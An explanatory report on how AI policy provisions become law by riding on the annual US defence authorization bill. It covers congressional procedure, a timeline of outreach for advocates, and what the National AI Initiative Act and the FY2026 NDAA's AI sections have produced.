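# Attaching AI provisions to must-pass bills in the US Congress

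## How a provision gets into the annual defence bill

A must-pass bill is one that nearly everyone in the US Congress expects to become law, because the consequences of letting it fail would be too serious. Members use such a bill as a vehicle by attaching proposals that have little chance of passing on their own. Staff call an attached provision a rider when the bill's main subject is something else. For people who work on AI policy, the most important vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy and authorizes defence spending. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the NDAA for fiscal year (FY) 2021, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 version. The government's fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so the FY2026 act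 dates from December 2025.

Congress used the defence bill for wider policy long before AI. The Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons, started as a proposed amendment to the NDAA, which Congress later used to expand it. In the FY2019 act, Congress effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Other riders have nothing to do with security. Mac Thornberry, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019, gives the example of paid parental leave for all federal employees, which became law in the FY2020 act. Thornberry (2021) writes in *The National Defense Authorization Act* that unrelated subjects were rare only a few years earlier, and that members now attach entire bills.

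### Why proposals need a vehicle

A bill can have majority support and still never come to a vote, mostly because time on the Senate floor is scarce. *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how senators can delay a bill. Senators may normally speak for as long as they wish, and ending debate over an objection, a step called cloture, usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Debate can then continue for up to 30 more hours. Opponents can use the same tactics against the motion to take up a bill, so the majority leader normally asks for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Because a delay takes floor time away from other bills, the mere threat of one gives a senator leverage over anything short of a major bill.

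The NDAA gets floor time every year, with or without an AI provision. FY2025 was the 64th fiscal year in a row with a defence authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and the FY2026 act made it 65. This is partly because many of the legal authorities in the act expire when the fiscal year ends. Thornberry puts more weight on how Congress writes the bill. Party leaders and their staffs now assemble most major bills, but hundreds of ordinary members get something into the NDAA and so have a reason to vote for it.

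### Permission and money

The NDAA authorizes spending but does not provide the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) defines an authorization as a provision that sets out what the government may do. It can create or continue a programme, impose restrictions and suggest a sum. An appropriation gives an agency the legal power to commit money and pay it out of the Treasury. House and Senate rules presume that the authorization comes first and the appropriation follows in a separate bill. A member who gets a new AI research programme into the NDAA has therefore secured its legal basis but still needs an appropriation to fund it.

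Authorizations and appropriations do not always match. The FY2025 NDAA authorized $883.7 billion, but the armed forces spent that entire year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends earlier funding. This was the first time that had happened, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Outside defence, Congress commonly funds programmes that have no current authorization. Thornberry cites an estimate that it appropriated about $332 billion for such programmes in FY2020.

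Congress can fund much of the government without renewing its authorizations, so it could probably do the same for much of the Pentagon. The NDAA is often months late without the department closing. Appropriations bills are must-pass in a stricter sense than the NDAA, because agencies cannot spend without them. But House rules bar policy language from appropriations bills unless the House waives the rule, which helps to explain why members attach policy proposals to the NDAA. The NDAA's must-pass status seems to rest as much on its unbroken record of passage, and on how many members have a stake in the text, as on legal need.

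### From the budget request to the committee vote

Work starts around the first Monday in February, when the president is due to send Congress a budget request. The Department of Defense also sends packages of proposed legislation. The House Armed Services Committee counts 30 proposals from the Trump administration in the final FY2026 act. The other main source of provisions is the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, whose members and professional staff bring ideas from hearings, briefings and visits to bases and companies, as well as unresolved disputes from the year before.

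During the spring, the chairs and their staffs turn this material into drafts, one for each subcommittee and a "chair's mark" for matters that span subcommittees. The chair decides what goes in. A provision included in a draft has a considerable advantage, because anyone who wants it out must win a vote to remove it.

The committees then hold markup sessions, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Subcommittees normally mark up their parts before the full committee meets. Thornberry says the full House committee handles 300 to 400 amendments a year. Staff work out the wording beforehand, so the committee accepts the great majority with little discussion and debates only 40 or 50. The House committee's session is public and can last 20 hours, while the Senate committee does most of its markup in private.

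Two House practices limit what members can add at this point. The committee often requires members to identify a cut elsewhere if their amendment raises spending. An amendment that touches another committee's subject needs a letter from that committee's chair giving up the committee's right to consider the bill separately. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same requirement covers the Armed Services chair's own draft.

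A proposal left out of the bill may still appear in the committee's report on it, which members cannot amend on the floor. Report language can direct an official to act by a set date. It has no legal force, but agencies generally treat it as an order from Congress, according to a second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), which covers the bill's structure.

### Amendments on the floor

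In the House, the Rules Committee and the majority leadership decide together which amendments members may offer. By Thornberry's count, the number filed rose from 355 for the FY2016 bill to 752 for the FY2021 bill, and the number allowed rose from 135 to 407. The House passes many of these in large bundles and takes recorded votes on only ten to twenty. The committee gives preference to amendments with at least 20 Democratic and 20 Republican backers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* (2026). Floor amendments can also strike or rewrite sections that the armed services committee approved.

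The Senate has no equivalent gatekeeper. The leaders of the bill negotiate which amendments get their own vote and put uncontroversial ones in a manager's package, which the chamber adopts as a whole. This usually requires unanimous consent, so any senator can withhold consent to win a concession. In October 2025 Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, refused to let the FY2026 bill move quickly until Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chair, promised a hearing on National Guard deployments in American cities. Wicker agreed within the hour, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes NDAA after securing amendments deal*. Floor votes can also stall the bill. In the summer of 2026, the House voted down the first set of terms for debating the FY2027 bill, and the Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to take it up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

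Riders can get into a bill despite the House's rule on relevance, known as the germaneness rule. The rule dates from 1789, and the present version forbids amendments on a "subject different from that under consideration". GPO's *Germaneness of Amendments*, a chapter of the official guide to House procedure, notes that the rule applies only if a member objects and that the House often waives it. When the Rules Committee clears an amendment, the terms of debate almost always protect it from such objections. An unrelated amendment's chances therefore depend on whether the committee is willing to clear it. In the Congress of 2023–24, the committee announced that it would clear no amendment that failed the germaneness test.

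Senators can generally offer an amendment on any subject to any bill. The Congressional Research Service report *The Amending Process in the Senate* lists the exceptions: appropriations and budget measures, bills on which the Senate has voted for cloture, and cases where a statute or unanimous consent agreement requires amendments to be relevant. Cloture is the exception that matters for the NDAA, because once the Senate has voted to limit debate on the bill, a senator needs unanimous consent to offer an unrelated amendment.

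### Whose consent a rider needs

The stronger barrier is a convention that applies to provisions outside defence, the subject the armed services committees cover. Such a provision needs the agreement of the "four corners", meaning the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. Controls on chip exports, for instance, belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. Where a subject falls to more than one committee in a chamber, more people have to agree.

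In November 2025, Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, invoked this convention against a proposal to add a ban on state AI laws to the FY2026 bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*, Rogers said that the four corners had not agreed and that this alone was a reason to oppose it. A repeal of sanctions on Syria was held up for the same reason that month, until Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, dropped an objection.

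The four corners are a custom that party leaders can push against, as the House leadership did over the AI ban. The armed services chairs still have good reason to defend it, because they need votes from both parties and a dispute over an unrelated provision can lose them some. When 81 Republicans voted against the House's FY2021 bill, Thornberry attributed much of the opposition to unrelated provisions, several of them about public land in the West.

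### The final text

Both chambers must pass identical text, so a small group has to merge their two versions. Traditionally, this group is a conference committee, made up mainly of members of the armed services committees. Members of other committees join for the parts within their jurisdiction. Conferences have become rare. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress* (2026) reports fewer than five, across all subjects, in each recent two-year Congress. The FY2022, FY2023, FY2025 and FY2026 defence bills had no conference, and the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated informally instead.

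Staff compare the two texts, settle minor differences and send the harder ones up to the members. The negotiators also consider the administration's objections. On the House's FY2021 bill, the administration sent thirteen pages covering nearly sixty objections, and the negotiators had to judge which of them might lead to a veto. Negotiators drop many provisions that have passed one chamber. The House's FY2020 bill, for example, included a repeal of the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq. No Republican voted for that bill, and the negotiators dropped the repeal.

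Negotiators can also add text. In a formal conference, the rules forbid them to insert matter that neither chamber passed or remove what both passed in identical form. These limits are looser when each chamber has passed its own complete version, as usually happens with the NDAA, and the House can waive them. The conference rules don't apply to informal talks. A rider can therefore enter the bill in the last weeks without an earlier vote in committee or on the floor, provided the negotiators accept it.

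After that, Congress votes on the whole package. Nobody can amend a conference report. One chamber sends an informal agreement to the other as an amendment, so senators could in principle change it again, but the majority leader can block them by filling every available slot for amendments. The method is powerful because a member who dislikes one rider must either accept it or vote against the entire defence bill.

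The president has the same choice, but no veto has left a year without a defence bill. Presidents vetoed the bill five times up to and including Barack Obama's veto of the FY2016 version in October 2015, and each time Congress adjusted the text and passed it again. Donald Trump vetoed the FY2021 bill, which contained the National AI Initiative Act, and Congress overrode the veto.

### The FY2026 bill, date by date

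The following dates and votes come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026).

| Date (2025) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | The president's budget documents reach Congress | |
| 8–9 July | Senate subcommittees and full committee mark up their bill | 26–1 |
| 11 July | House committee leaders release their drafts | |
| 15 July | House committee marks up its bill | 55–2 |
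| 4 September | Senate takes up its bill | |
| 10 September | House passes its bill | 231–196 |
| 9 October | Senate passes its bill | 77–20 |
| 8 December | Negotiators release the final text | |
| 10 December | House passes the final text | 312–112 |
| 17 December | Senate passes the final text | 77–20 |
| 18 December | The president signs | |

The bill did not follow the usual process that year. The budget documents came three months late, and the House subcommittees skipped their markups, so the full committee session was the only one where members could amend the draft. In the Senate, the bill stalled for a month because senators who wanted votes on their amendments objected to proceeding. By late September, leaders were considering going straight to the final negotiations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress* (2025).

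The deal that ended the impasse on 9 October provided for 17 separate amendment votes and a manager's package of 48 amendments. The package passed by voice vote, as did a separate amendment from John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, to restrict US investment in certain technologies in China. Three Democratic amendments on the use of troops and officers inside the United States failed narrowly in recorded votes. Amendments that both sides had settled in advance had much better prospects than those that divided the parties.

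Two months of informal talks followed. The final text won 81 more votes in the House than the House's own version had in September, which suggests that the negotiators had removed some of what members had objected to. They used an unrelated Senate bill, S. 1071, as its formal shell. Most members had little time to read the text. A notice on the House Rules Committee's *S. 1071* (2025) page shows that the committee scheduled its meeting on the text for the afternoon after its release. The full House voted the day after the meeting. The act became law 78 days into the fiscal year it covered, compared with an average of 45 days since FY1977.

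## What the advice says, and whom to approach when

Most of the published advice on the defence bill comes from people who lobby Congress or brief its staff. They recommend using the bill because AI proposals have few other realistic routes into law. They also tell outsiders to start months before the final vote and to bring wording that a congressional office can use.

### Why advocates favour the defence bill

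In July 2024 Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Axios, "I don't see a megabill coming in on AI." He expected Congress to handle the subject "on a committee-by-committee basis". If he is right, advocates need a committee whose bills regularly become law, and the armed services committees get a bill enacted every year.

Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law and AI in July 2026, expected few other bills that could carry AI provisions in a midterm election year, so they thought the FY2027 bill might attract even more of them than the last one. They also pointed out that Congress uses the bill to build on its own earlier work. Three successive acts required the Pentagon to report to Congress, first on changes to its autonomous weapons policy, then on the weapons it approved, and then on waivers. An office may find it easier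 to extend a requirement like this than to create one.

Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, wrote in 2025 that the NDAA and annual appropriations were essentially the only two bills Congress must pass each year. Industry lobbyists reason the same way. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the NDAA "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). The pressure to attach provisions to these bills is greater in even-numbered years, when a two-year Congress ends and every unpassed bill dies. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, tells newcomers that members may combine several bills as that deadline approaches.

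### What congressional staff ask for

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, one of the more detailed accounts, describes 50 to 70 meetings that an advocate writing as Orpheus held in May and June 2023. Many staffers asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, and they wanted to see an idea written up like a bill, even a short one. Orpheus started bringing a one-page summary about halfway through and wished they had started sooner. The meetings mostly moved AI risk up the offices' priority lists. After a reader raised the role of committees, Orpheus agreed that committees are especially important to anyone pushing specific legislation.

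That fits the findings of the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, which learned from interviews and a survey of staffers, scientists and lobbyists that committee staff often evaluate technical information and make decisions on legislation. A member who sits on neither armed services committee can still sponsor a floor amendment, but meeting with one is a less direct way to get a provision into the draft.

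Advocates also need a specific request. The MIT Communication Lab, which advises scientists on meetings in Congress, suggests asking a member to sponsor a bill or sign a letter about appropriations, and sending a follow-up email the same day if possible. Green-Lowe adds that staffers often ask what other groups think of a proposal, because most offices only want to support bills that are likely to pass. The Center for AI Policy was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe thought the lack of other endorsements signalled to Congress that experts did not consider the risk important.

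### An outreach calendar

The calendar below applies this advice to the stages of the bill. The months are approximate because the House committee held its 2025 markup in July and its 2026 markup in June.

| When | Whom to approach | What to bring |
|---|---|---|
| January to April, while staff write the drafts | Armed services committee staff, and members of those committees who might sponsor the proposal | Bill text and a one-page explanation |
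| May to July, between the release of a draft and markup | Committee members willing to offer an amendment, and the chair of any other committee whose subject it touches | Amendment text, with a matching cut if it costs money, and report language as a fallback |
| Summer and autumn, before floor votes | In the House, sponsors from both parties and the Rules Committee. In the Senate, the bill's leaders, who assemble the manager's package | Amendment text that the relevant committees have accepted, and endorsements |
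| Autumn to December, during the final talks | The four leaders of the armed services committees and, for subjects outside defence, the four corners | A letter that names the sections to keep, change or drop, with compromise wording |
| After the president signs | Pentagon officials and committee staff | Replies to requests for information, and questions for briefings and hearings |

The first row matters most for a new proposal because text is hard to remove from the chair's draft. In January 2025, Mondaq (2025) carried legal guidance advising communications companies to plan early, since the armed services committees aim to act before the summer. Rye Barcott (2026), who runs With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, sent the Senate a letter listing requests in March 2026. One appendix described the proposals and another gave their legislative text. Several of the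 proposals were bills that members had already introduced, so they already had sponsors. One item concerned China's progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most mental tasks.

Members of Congress also time their bills to committee markups. Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, before the Senate committee's markup, according to Just Security, a legal and policy journal. The committee can then borrow finished wording from a bill, even if that bill never gets its own vote.

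### Three interventions in 2026

On 3 June 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network wrote to the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate armed services committees. They wanted the law to require a human operator to approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise real judgment. They argued that existing policy left a gap. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define the phrase, and officials can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

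The groups chose their messengers and their moment well. Their letter opened with a speech from the week before, in which Vice President J.D. Vance had said that humans must make decisions over life and death. In their press release, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, the groups noted that one signer had been general counsel of the Army and another the Pentagon's director of AI policy. But they offered no bill text, and the House committee approved its bill late the next day, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Staff usually settle the wording of amendments before the session, so a letter sent one day ahead could support an amendment already in circulation but was unlikely to produce a new one. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already criticised the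 House draft in May for lacking clear standards for testing and deploying advanced AI.

The Senate committee finished its markup on 10 June. Its bill included new rules on autonomous weapons that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase the three groups had criticised as undefined. Basumallik and colleagues describe the Senate text as much more detailed than the House's, which mainly requires the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year. The groups got part of what they wanted from one committee, but senators had introduced their own bills on the subject, so the timing does not show that the letter caused this.

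The business lobby wrote later and made a different kind of request. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, and Cooper and Burke (2026) could compare it with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the same four leaders on 6 October. It identified provisions by bill and section number, asking the leaders to keep Section 1706 of the House bill, which would extend a law on sharing information about cyber threats, and to drop Section 815 of the Senate bill, which would restrict share buybacks and dividends at defence contractors. Negotiators can act directly on such requests because their job is to choose between two existing texts.

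Allison McManus of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for new safeguards even later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October. McManus urged Congress to use the FY2027 act to make the Pentagon protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops military AI. By then the House had finished amending its bill, so advocates could seek changes only on the Senate floor or in the final talks. At that point, an advocate is more likely to succeed by defending language already in one chamber's text, such as the Senate committee's weapons rules, than by asking for something in neither.

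### Other vehicles

Appropriations bills are the natural choice for a proposal that mainly needs money, but they can pass late. The president signed the FY2026 bill covering the main science accounts on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026). In a worse year, Congress may pass only a stopgap, as it did for defence in FY2025, and a new programme may have to wait another year. Appropriations bills are also a poor fit for proposals that would regulate companies or agencies, because policy language is restricted in the House versions.

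The intelligence authorization sets policy for the intelligence agencies each year. For FY2026 Congress passed it inside the NDAA, so advocates had to follow the defence bill's schedule when working with the intelligence committees. The authorization directed the agencies to expand their use of common AI tools and to evaluate commercial ones in classified settings, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

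Other laws expire every few years unless Congress renews them. An AI provision could in principle be attached to a renewal, but the renewal may itself have to be attached to a larger bill. The cyber law that the Chamber wanted to extend was due to expire in December 2026, and its supporters were relying on the NDAA to extend it. The Senate committee had also added a short extension for the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods.

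### How well the evidence supports the advice

It is hard to count how often AI bills become law on their own or as part of a must-pass bill, because a bill's official status does not change when negotiators copy its text into the NDAA. The American Action Forum, a think tank, publishes a table of AI bills in the current Congress with their sponsors and the committees considering them. Anyone calculating a success rate from such a table would have to compare each bill with the text of every larger act and decide how much rewording still counts as the same proposal.

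Even an accurate count would not show how much the NDAA helps, because the proposals that get into it tend to be those that both parties and both chambers already accept. For example, the FY2026 act created a Pentagon committee to prepare for AGI. The final text drew on Section 1626 of the Senate's bill and Section 235 of the House's, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, so both chambers had backed a version before the negotiators met. The NDAA probably still made a difference, since an uncontroversial proposal can wait years for floor time. But the committee's success is weak evidence about the prospects of a proposal that a committee chair or a large industry opposes. A fairer test would compare the outcomes of proposals with similar support, some in the NDAA and some outside it.

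Advocates' own records have a related weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims a part in three of the five "wins" on its list, including the AGI committee, but the list omits failed requests. Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Several offices invited the Center for AI Policy to propose additions to the FY2026 defence and appropriations bills, and it submitted fifteen. Those figures show that a small group can get access, but Green-Lowe was writing before Congress had settled either bill, so the outcome of the proposals was not yet known. Three offices had earlier accepted the group's edits to their own AI bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, in a post that was also an appeal for funding. The watchdog group POGO has published a check of its own FY2027 requests against the bill.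 If more groups did this, outsiders could compare successes with failures.

The clearest warning against waiting for the end of the year comes from 2024. That September, Senate negotiators hoped to add several AI and technology provisions to the defence bill, and a manager's package of 93 amendments was already public, according to Axios (2024). House Speaker Mike Johnson and then-Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer were also working on a package of AI bills. They planned to attach it to must-pass legislation in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

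The package never materialised, despite support from the leaders of both chambers. Axios reported that the final defence bill, released in December, contained few AI provisions. Negotiators left out a bill to authorise the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, and another to renew the National Quantum Initiative Act.

A more modest proposal, a pilot programme for AI software in military shipyards and depots, did survive. It had been in the Senate committee's bill since the summer, which supports the advice to start early. But it was also an ordinary defence matter within the armed services committees' jurisdiction, while the research resource and the quantum programme were largely civilian. The late package may have failed because of its subject as much as its timing.

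## What AI provisions enacted this way have done

The National AI Initiative Act, a largely civilian AI bill, became law as part of an earlier NDAA and is old enough to judge by its results. The AI provisions of the FY2026 NDAA are mostly orders to the Pentagon, and their most important deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028.

### How the National AI Initiative Act passed

Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced the legislation as a separate bill on 12 March 2020. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6216* (2020) lists five cosponsors, three of them Republicans, including Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior minority member. Companies and industry associations endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA*.

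The bill got into the NDAA through an amendment: Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered a version of it when the House Armed Services Committee marked up the FY2021 bill. In a House Science Committee (2020) statement that December, Johnson and Lucas thanked the Senate Commerce Committee for its contribution. So the rider had the support of both leaders of the responsible House committee and help from its Senate counterpart, which is roughly what the four corners convention requires. The rider became Division E of the final act.

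President Trump vetoed the act on 23 December 2020. His main objections were unrelated to AI. The act did not repeal Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and it provided for renaming military bases that honoured Confederates. The House overrode the veto on 28 December and the Senate on 1 January 2021. Days before Trump's administration ended, the White House set up the coordinating office that Division E required, according to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*.

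### What the act created

Division E requires the president to run a National AI Initiative for ten years. The initiative's coordinating office is part of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and serves as the government's point of contact on AI for companies, universities and the public. A committee of federal agencies writes a strategic plan and updates it at least every three years. A second committee, made up of outside experts, advises the president on subjects including progress toward AGI.

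The act also defined AI in law as machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. Congress has not used this definition consistently. Section 1535 of the FY2026 act uses an older one from the FY2019 NDAA.

The *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, authorized a total of about $6.35 billion for FY2021 to FY2025, mostly for research. It authorized $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $1.15 billion for the Department of Energy. Another $391 million was for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and $10 million was for NOAA, the weather and oceans agency. The act only authorized this money, so Congress still had to appropriate it.

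### What came of it

The clearest product is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to building trustworthy AI systems and reducing their risks. The act gave NIST two years to develop it, and NIST published the first version in January 2023, within weeks of the deadline. The act made the framework voluntary for companies, but Division E requires the Department of Energy to issue AI risk policies consistent with NIST's work.

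The act deserves less credit for the National AI Research Institutes, which are university-led partnerships, because NSF announced the first of them in August 2020, before the act passed. Division E gave the programme a firmer legal basis and set renewable five-year awards. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, a government budget report, presents the institutes as something the act calls for. They have continued through changes of president from Republican to Democrat and back. In 2025 NSF, with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub to connect them.

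Congress did not provide all the money it had authorized. The act authorized about $1,005 million for AI research and education at NSF for FY2024. NSF planned $636 million in AI funding that year, less than two-thirds of the authorized amount, and requested $655 million for FY2026, according to its budget documents. The comparison is rough because NSF's AI total may not cover exactly the same activities as the act.

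The advisory committee started late and now seems to be inactive. The act required the committee's first report within a year, by January 2022, but the Department of Commerce did not appoint the first 27 members until April 2022, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. In January 2025 the members voted for a draft report advising the incoming Trump administration on ten priorities, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). In July 2026 NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no scheduled meetings and had instructions to email for a list of members.

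The AI committee still formally exists. In February 2025, the Department of Commerce ended 14 of its advisory committees, none of them required by statute. The department's *Federal Advisory Committees* still listed the AI committee in September 2026. Being required by statute probably protected it from abolition, but the statute sets no minimum number of meetings.

A task force that the act created also finished its work, but with limited effect. It published a plan for the National AI Research Resource in January 2023, and NSF started a pilot a year later. Congress left the bill to authorize a permanent version out of the 2024 defence act. On 25 June 2026, more than five years after Congress ordered the plan, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize the resource (Govly, 2026).

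### What remains in 2026

The funding authorizations ended with FY2025. The Initiative itself continues until 1 January 2031, and NIST's duties should last longer because Division E wrote them into the agency's governing statute. Agencies can keep funding the work without a new authorization, but the Trump administration has proposed large cuts, which Congress can reject. It sought to cut $325 million from NIST in FY2026, a figure Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, raised at a hearing covered by GovExec (2026). For FY2027 it proposed cutting NSF by 54%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026).

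The White House science office, which includes the Initiative's coordinating office, has $8 million and an estimated 33 positions for all its work in FY2026, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). NIST's AI work has changed direction. Its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and its AI Safety Consortium dropped "Safety" from its name in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

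Members of Congress are still building on the act. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January 2026 hearing, lists reauthorizing the act among the committee's aims. A bill from June 2026, tracked in FastDemocracy's *HR 9363* (2026), would amend the act to establish a centre for AI research and evaluation.

### The FY2026 provisions and their deadlines

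Four sections of the FY2026 act matter most for how the Pentagon governs its AI.

| Section | What it requires | Main dates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1535 | A steering committee on advanced AI | Set up by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 | Existence not publicly confirmed; report not yet due |
| 1533 | A standard framework for assessing AI models | Team in place by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 | First date has passed, outcome unclear |
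| 1513 | Security rules for AI contractors | Progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026 | Date has passed, outcome unclear |
| 1061 | Notice to Congress of waivers from the autonomous weapons policy | Within 30 days of each waiver | Applies only when the Pentagon grants a waiver |

Section 1535 requires the AGI committee mentioned earlier. Mike Rounds had also introduced it as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), with the same April deadline. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the military services sit on it. The committee must forecast how AGI might develop, study what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than any that exist. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), requires a meeting every three months and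 a public version of the report. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

By 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had formed the committee, according to Basumallik and colleagues, and it appears not to have announced one since. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law does not require it to announce the committee's formation. The report will be the first real test, but if the committee met on schedule, it will have held only three or four meetings before the report is due.

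Section 1533 requires a team from across the department, led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, to write the framework, which must cover performance, testing, security and ethical principles. That official's office was renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026, but its mission did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The assessments due by January 2028 cover only "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year in the department. Systems still in research or testing are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this leaves out powerful models available to only a few people, which may be the riskiest.

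Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to set security practices for AI systems, covering threats such as malicious insiders and corrupted training data. The Pentagon must then apply them to contractors by amending its purchasing rules or taking "other similar action". The law also requires officials to weigh the security benefits against the downsides of slowing AI development. They may well favour speed, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

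Outsiders can't easily check compliance with Sections 1533 and 1513, because the Pentagon reports its progress on both to the defence committees. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, list the June deadlines but don't say whether officials met them.

### How one requirement grew

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon throughout; a person might study the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

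The FY2024 defense authorization act required the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons, and to explain the reasons for the change. The FY2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the FY2026 act shortened the deadline for reporting each waiver to 30 days and requires an unclassified notice that describes the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

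The FY2027 drafts would do more than require reports. The House version would require a policy update within a year that includes procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for each use of force. The Senate version would put the review process into law. According to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would also set standards for human judgment and testing, prohibit some uses and create a central record of incidents. Officials could no longer remove those requirements by rewriting the directive. The draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still grant them.

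The president has moved faster than Congress. In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, he told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The 90 days ended on 3 September. Any change would trigger the briefing required by the FY2024 act, so the defence committees should learn what changed and why while they negotiate the FY2027 bill.

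### Reports and committees without much force

Much of what Congress has enacted only requires people to meet, study and report. Section 1535 gives its committee on AGI no staff or budget, and the committee's busy members can delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. Section 1533 sets no minimum standard for models and leaves terms such as "governance structures" undefined. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such committees sometimes do more to show that Congress is concerned than to prompt serious action.

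Congress has authorized a similar committee before. The FY2021 act allowed the defense secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology, also with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman as members, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). Its authority expired in October 2024, and a year later Congress was writing another one into law. Authorized positions can also go unfilled. By February 2026, the office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions, according to a finding by Congress's audit agency reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

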